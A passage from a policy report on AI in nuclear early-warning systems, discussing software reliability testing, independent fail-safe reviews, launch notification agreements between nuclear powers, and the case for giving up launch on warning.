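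The request for published policies is the most practical part of the resolution. Other governments could see whether a policy covered warning and advice or only the final order, though publication would not prove that the government followed it. The Assembly also put the subject on its agenda for 2026.

### Rules for the warning system

A government can write rules for its own warning software without waiting for a treaty. It bears the burden of those rules but also gets much of the benefit, since a country that launches by mistake should expect retaliation.

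| Rule | Failure it addresses | Main cost | What a rival could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate sensor assessments | One software fault that looks like two confirmations | Extra equipment and possibly minutes of delay | A published rule, but not the software |
| Reliability thresholds | Software that errs too often | Long tests and slower adoption | A published standard, but not the results |
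| Tests against past false alarms | Repeats of known mistakes | Staff time and a separate test site | Very little |
| New approval for each new use | Gradual spread into more sensitive decisions | Slower adoption | Very little |
| Independent fail-safe reviews | Faults in the connections between systems | Access to secrets for outside reviewers | That a review took place |

Keeping the satellite and radar results separate until the crew has seen both preserves the independent check that sensor fusion can remove. Publishing such a rule could reassure a rival that one faulty program would not set off a launch. But an attacker would also learn that blinding the radars could delay retaliation, so governments have a reason to keep the details secret.

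Reliability is harder to regulate because the errors that matter most are rare. After its 2026 roundtable, the Federation of American Scientists concluded that nuclear uses would probably need a much higher reliability threshold than ordinary software, but it did not suggest a number.

It is difficult to show by testing that a program's error rate is very low. As a statistical rule of thumb, if a program makes no errors in a series of independent trials, one can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below three divided by the number of trials. Ten years of daily data without a false alarm would show only that the program produces fewer than about one false alarm every three years. Showing that it produces false alarms on fewer than one day in 100,000 would take 300,000 days without an error, or about 820 years. Developers can create extra trials by altering old recordings, but thousands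 of altered recordings of the same cloud are not independent trials.

A very low false-alarm rate is easier to verify when separate programs assess satellite and radar data. About eight years of error-free data from each program could show that it gives a false alarm on fewer than one day in 1,000. If their errors were independent, both would give a false alarm on the same day less than once in a million days. Testing a single fused program to that standard would take more than 8,000 years of data. The calculation fails if the two programs share training data or computers, because their errors may not be independent. A false-alarm threshold for each program is therefore of little use without a rule that keeps the programs separate.

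The same statistics apply to missed attacks. A program would have to detect about 300 attacks in a row to show that it misses fewer than 1%. Any estimate of the miss rate would have to come from simulated attacks.

Tests against past false alarms can expose software that would repeat an old mistake, though they can't establish its false-alarm rate. Developers who know the cases in advance could train the program to pass, so outside testers should keep some of the cases secret. A test of the sensor software alone would also miss the American alarms of 1979 and 1980, which arose in the computers that handled data after it left the sensors. To cover such failures, testers would have to insert errors into the messages and displays and see whether the crew noticed.

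Such tests are themselves dangerous. Test data on live screens caused the alarm of November 1979, so the tests need separate equipment, with no connection that could carry data from a simulated attack to a real command center.

The Federation of American Scientists memo on risk assessment also proposes testing the operators. They would use the software in realistic conditions, including when tired, distracted or under pressure, while a team posing as attackers tried to deceive the system. The Pentagon, Strategic Command and the agency that maintains US warheads would help write the standards, which Strategic Command and the Pentagon's AI office would then apply.

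If Strategic Command ran the tests, they would be done by people who understand the equipment, but the command would also be judging software it wants to use. The memo proposes adding AI specialists to the Nuclear Weapons Council, which oversees decisions on the US arsenal. They would add expertise but not independence, and the memo doesn't set a minimum score that a system must reach before it can be used.

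A program that passed its tests can also end up being used for a job it was never tested for. Suppose crews at Buckley use a filter to sort doubtful missile tracks. A few years later, its score might appear on NORAD's main display, and then in the president's briefing, without any change to the program. The Federation of American Scientists recommends "firebreaks", meaning that each move into a more sensitive job would require new review, testing and authorization. Of the five rules, this one probably offers the most benefit for the effort, because it requires little new technology and addresses the usual way software spreads. It conflicts with the Pentagon's "AI-first" strategy of January 2026, which aims to speed up adoption.

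### Reviews by outsiders

A fail-safe review is an independent study of how a country's nuclear systems might lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former US ambassador to the United Nations, led one for the United States in the early 1990s, and the Biden administration began another.

*AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026) calls for new fail-safe reviews in every nuclear-armed country. Isabelle Williams, who wrote it for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington security group, argues that earlier reviews assumed systems mostly behave as designed and engineers can test them adequately. AI weakens both assumptions. Williams also considers human control an insufficient safeguard if leaders depend on AI assessments or must decide too quickly to do without them.

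A review can find problems that tests of a single program would miss. Reviewers could trace every path that an AI-written summary or score takes to the people on an emergency call, including through intelligence reports that the warning crews did not produce. A similar review before November 1979 might have found that test software could reach NORAD's live display.

But software changes faster than reviewers work. If a review takes two years and the contractor delivers new software every six months, the findings may apply to a system that crews no longer use. Each update would therefore still need its own testing, and a major new use of AI should prompt a new review.

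No nuclear-armed government seems to oppose the idea publicly, but outsiders cannot judge how well a review worked, because publishing its findings would show an enemy where the system is weak. Governments could still exchange methods. Su and colleagues suggest that cooperating nuclear states develop common ways to assess AI risks, much as they once cooperated on permissive action links, the locks that prevent anyone from arming or launching a weapon without a code. Rivals could share the questions that reviewers should ask without revealing their own answers.

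### Agreements to share launch information

Advance notice of a launch makes it less likely that someone will mistake a real rocket for an attack, an error that better sensors cannot prevent. Most agreements on sharing such information predate the current concern about AI.

| Arrangement | Nuclear-armed participants | What they share | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident Measures Agreement, 1971 | United States, Russia | Urgent notice of unexplained nuclear incidents and warning system detections | Formally in force |
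| Launch notification agreement, 1988 | United States, Russia | At least 24 hours' notice of long-range and submarine missile launches | Operating |
| Joint Data Exchange Center, 2000 | United States, Russia | Data from each side's warning systems | Never opened |
| Hague Code of Conduct, 2002 | United States, Russia, Britain, France, India | Notice of ballistic missile and space launches, and yearly reports | Operating, but voluntary |
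| India-Pakistan agreement, 2005 | India, Pakistan | At least three days' notice of ballistic missile tests | Formally in force |
| China-Russia agreement, 2009 | China, Russia | Notice of some missile and space launches | Extended for ten years in 2020 |

The 1971 agreement comes closest to dealing with false alarms. Each side must tell the other immediately if its warning system detects unidentified objects or there are signs of interference with the system, when either could create a risk of nuclear war. The agreement was in force during the alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983, but there is no public record that either government used it during one.

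The condition about a risk of war may discourage calls. Officers who quickly decide that an alarm is false can conclude that there is no risk and no need to call, while officers who believe the alarm may not want to alert the supposed attacker. A simpler rule would require a message within a few hours of any false alarm that led one side to move its forces. Under such a rule, Moscow might have received an explanation in November 1979 before Brezhnev wrote to complain. The sender would have to admit an embarrassing fault, but the other side would probably have seen the sender's aircraft anyway.

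Under the 1988 agreement, Washington and Moscow notify each other of the planned date, launch area and impact area for each launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. An attacker could use a false notice to disguise a real attack, but the notice would cover only the number of missiles it listed, and radar would soon show where they were heading. The agreement does not cover other countries' rockets, so it did not apply to the Norwegian launch in 1995.

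The Hague Code is broader because it includes space rockets and has more than 140 member states. Austria runs the office through which they exchange launch notices. Compliance is unusually easy to check because any country with warning satellites can detect an unannounced launch. China, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have not joined.

The most important gap for the United States is the lack of a missile launch notification agreement with China. Beijing gave Washington some notice before it fired a long-range missile into the Pacific in September 2024, but it had no standing obligation to do so. China already has a notification agreement with Russia, which suggests that it could accept one with the United States if it saw a political benefit. Both sides would give up very little by signing one.

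The India-Pakistan agreement covers planned tests of ballistic missiles. It did not apply to the BrahMos that India fired by accident in 2022, because the BrahMos is a cruise missile and nobody planned the launch. During the fighting of May 2025, Pakistan had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming BrahMos carried a nuclear warhead, according to an adviser to its prime minister whom Su and colleagues cite. Adding cruise missile tests to the agreement would reduce surprises in peacetime but not in a war, when neither side would announce its strikes.

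Software that compares these notices with new tracks should show the crew both. If it deleted every track that matched a notice, an attacker could exploit that to hide a missile.

### The center that never opened

Clinton and Putin agreed in June 2000 to set up the Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow. American and Russian officers would have sat in the same building and shared what their satellites and radars detected, including the time and place of each launch, the type of missile and its direction. The two countries had already tried something similar for a few weeks around New Year 2000, when Russian officers joined Americans in Colorado Springs in case the date change caused computer errors.

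Disputes over taxes and legal liability held up the permanent center, and disagreements over missile defense later made it harder to revive. Russia's war in Ukraine has since ended most of the cooperation the center would need.

The center would have been most useful for launches by other countries. If Russian radar had picked up a rocket off Norway, an American officer could have confirmed where it came from and where it was going, and the Russians would have had little reason to suspect a trick. The center would have helped less if Russian satellites had appeared to detect an American attack. The American screen would have shown no launch, but the Russians could not have taken that as proof, because an attacking government would also have shown them an empty screen.

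Shared data could also reveal a failing sensor, if one country's satellites repeatedly missed launches that the other's detected. The country could then repair its system, but its rival would also learn what the system could not detect. Militaries are likely to regard this as the main risk of sharing, and machine learning increases it, because software can find patterns that officers would miss in years of detections.

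### Giving up launch on warning

If the United States gave up launch on warning, a president who believed a false alarm would wait for a nuclear explosion before retaliating. No explosion would come, so the president would not launch. This would protect against errors from a sensor, a computer chip or a machine-learning program, without depending on anyone's ability to test the software.

Suppose, using invented figures, that one false alarm reaches an American president every 20 years and each has a 2% chance of causing a launch. The risk of a launch is then one in 1,000 a year. Software that halved the number of false alarms would cut that risk to one in 2,000, while a firm decision to wait would remove nearly all of it. A president might still order a first strike out of fear, or mistake a single accidental explosion for the start of an attack.

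American presidents have taken partial steps in this direction. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took the bomber force and 450 older Minuteman missiles off alert. In 2013 President Obama told the Pentagon to look for ways to rely less on launch under attack, while keeping the ability to do it.

The simplest way to give up the option is for a president to renounce it publicly, but a rival could not verify the pledge and a later president could reverse it. Removing the option from war plans and training would last longer because crews would lose practice at it, but a rival could not see that change either. A physical change, such as storing warheads away from the missiles, would be the easiest to verify. New START inspectors used to count warheads on missiles, so the methods exist even though the treaty has expired.

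Removing warheads also raises the strongest worry about stability. In a crisis both sides might rush to put their warheads back, and whichever finished first would have an advantage. Each side would see the other doing this and could mistake it for preparation to attack. This is a good argument against removing warheads without a careful agreement, but it does not apply to a president who leaves the missiles ready and decides not to fire them on warning.

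Defenders of the option to launch on warning reply that the United States could lose its roughly 400 land-based missiles if it waits. American submarines could still retaliate, but the defenders doubt that the submarines will always be safe. Su and colleagues cite a 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US weapons laboratory, which warned that AI and better sensors could help an enemy find submarines. The report recommended missiles that move by road. These could survive an attack without launching first, which makes them a possible alternative to launch on warning. They would be expensive, and communities along the roads might object.

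For the United States, the possible loss of the people who give the orders seems a better reason for caution about waiting than the loss of the silos. Submarines are of little use for retaliation if an attack kills the president and successors or destroys the links to the crews. Waiting therefore requires a command system that can work after nuclear explosions, and Strategic Command expects the system's performance to decline during a war. Airborne command posts and backup communications reduce the danger, but nobody can test them in a real attack.

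Submarines also weaken the older argument that the option deters an attack on the silos, because an attacker that destroyed every silo would still face enormous retaliation from the submarines. And the silos would still absorb a large share of the attacker's warheads even if the president intended to wait.

Russia would lose a larger share of its force by waiting than the United States would, so it would probably want something in return for agreeing to wait, such as limits on American missile defenses. Yang Chengjun, a retired officer of China's missile force, has said that China can retaliate before an enemy's nuclear weapons land. Su and colleagues find that states seem to be holding more firmly to these postures.

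AI could strengthen that trend even if nobody uses it in a warning system. A government that thinks an enemy's software can find its own mobile missiles and submarines has more reason to fire early. Pledges of human control do not address this fear. Limits on tracking an enemy's nuclear forces might, but they would be hard to verify and would require militaries to give up an advantage.

Su and colleagues think that the danger of launching on AI-generated information could give governments something to negotiate. A modest agreement might let them keep the option of launching on warning but forbid its use until people had checked the software's assessment against data from two kinds of sensor. Commanders could object that the check might use up the few minutes they would have to launch. If so, a government could launch on warning only by relying on software that nobody had time to check.
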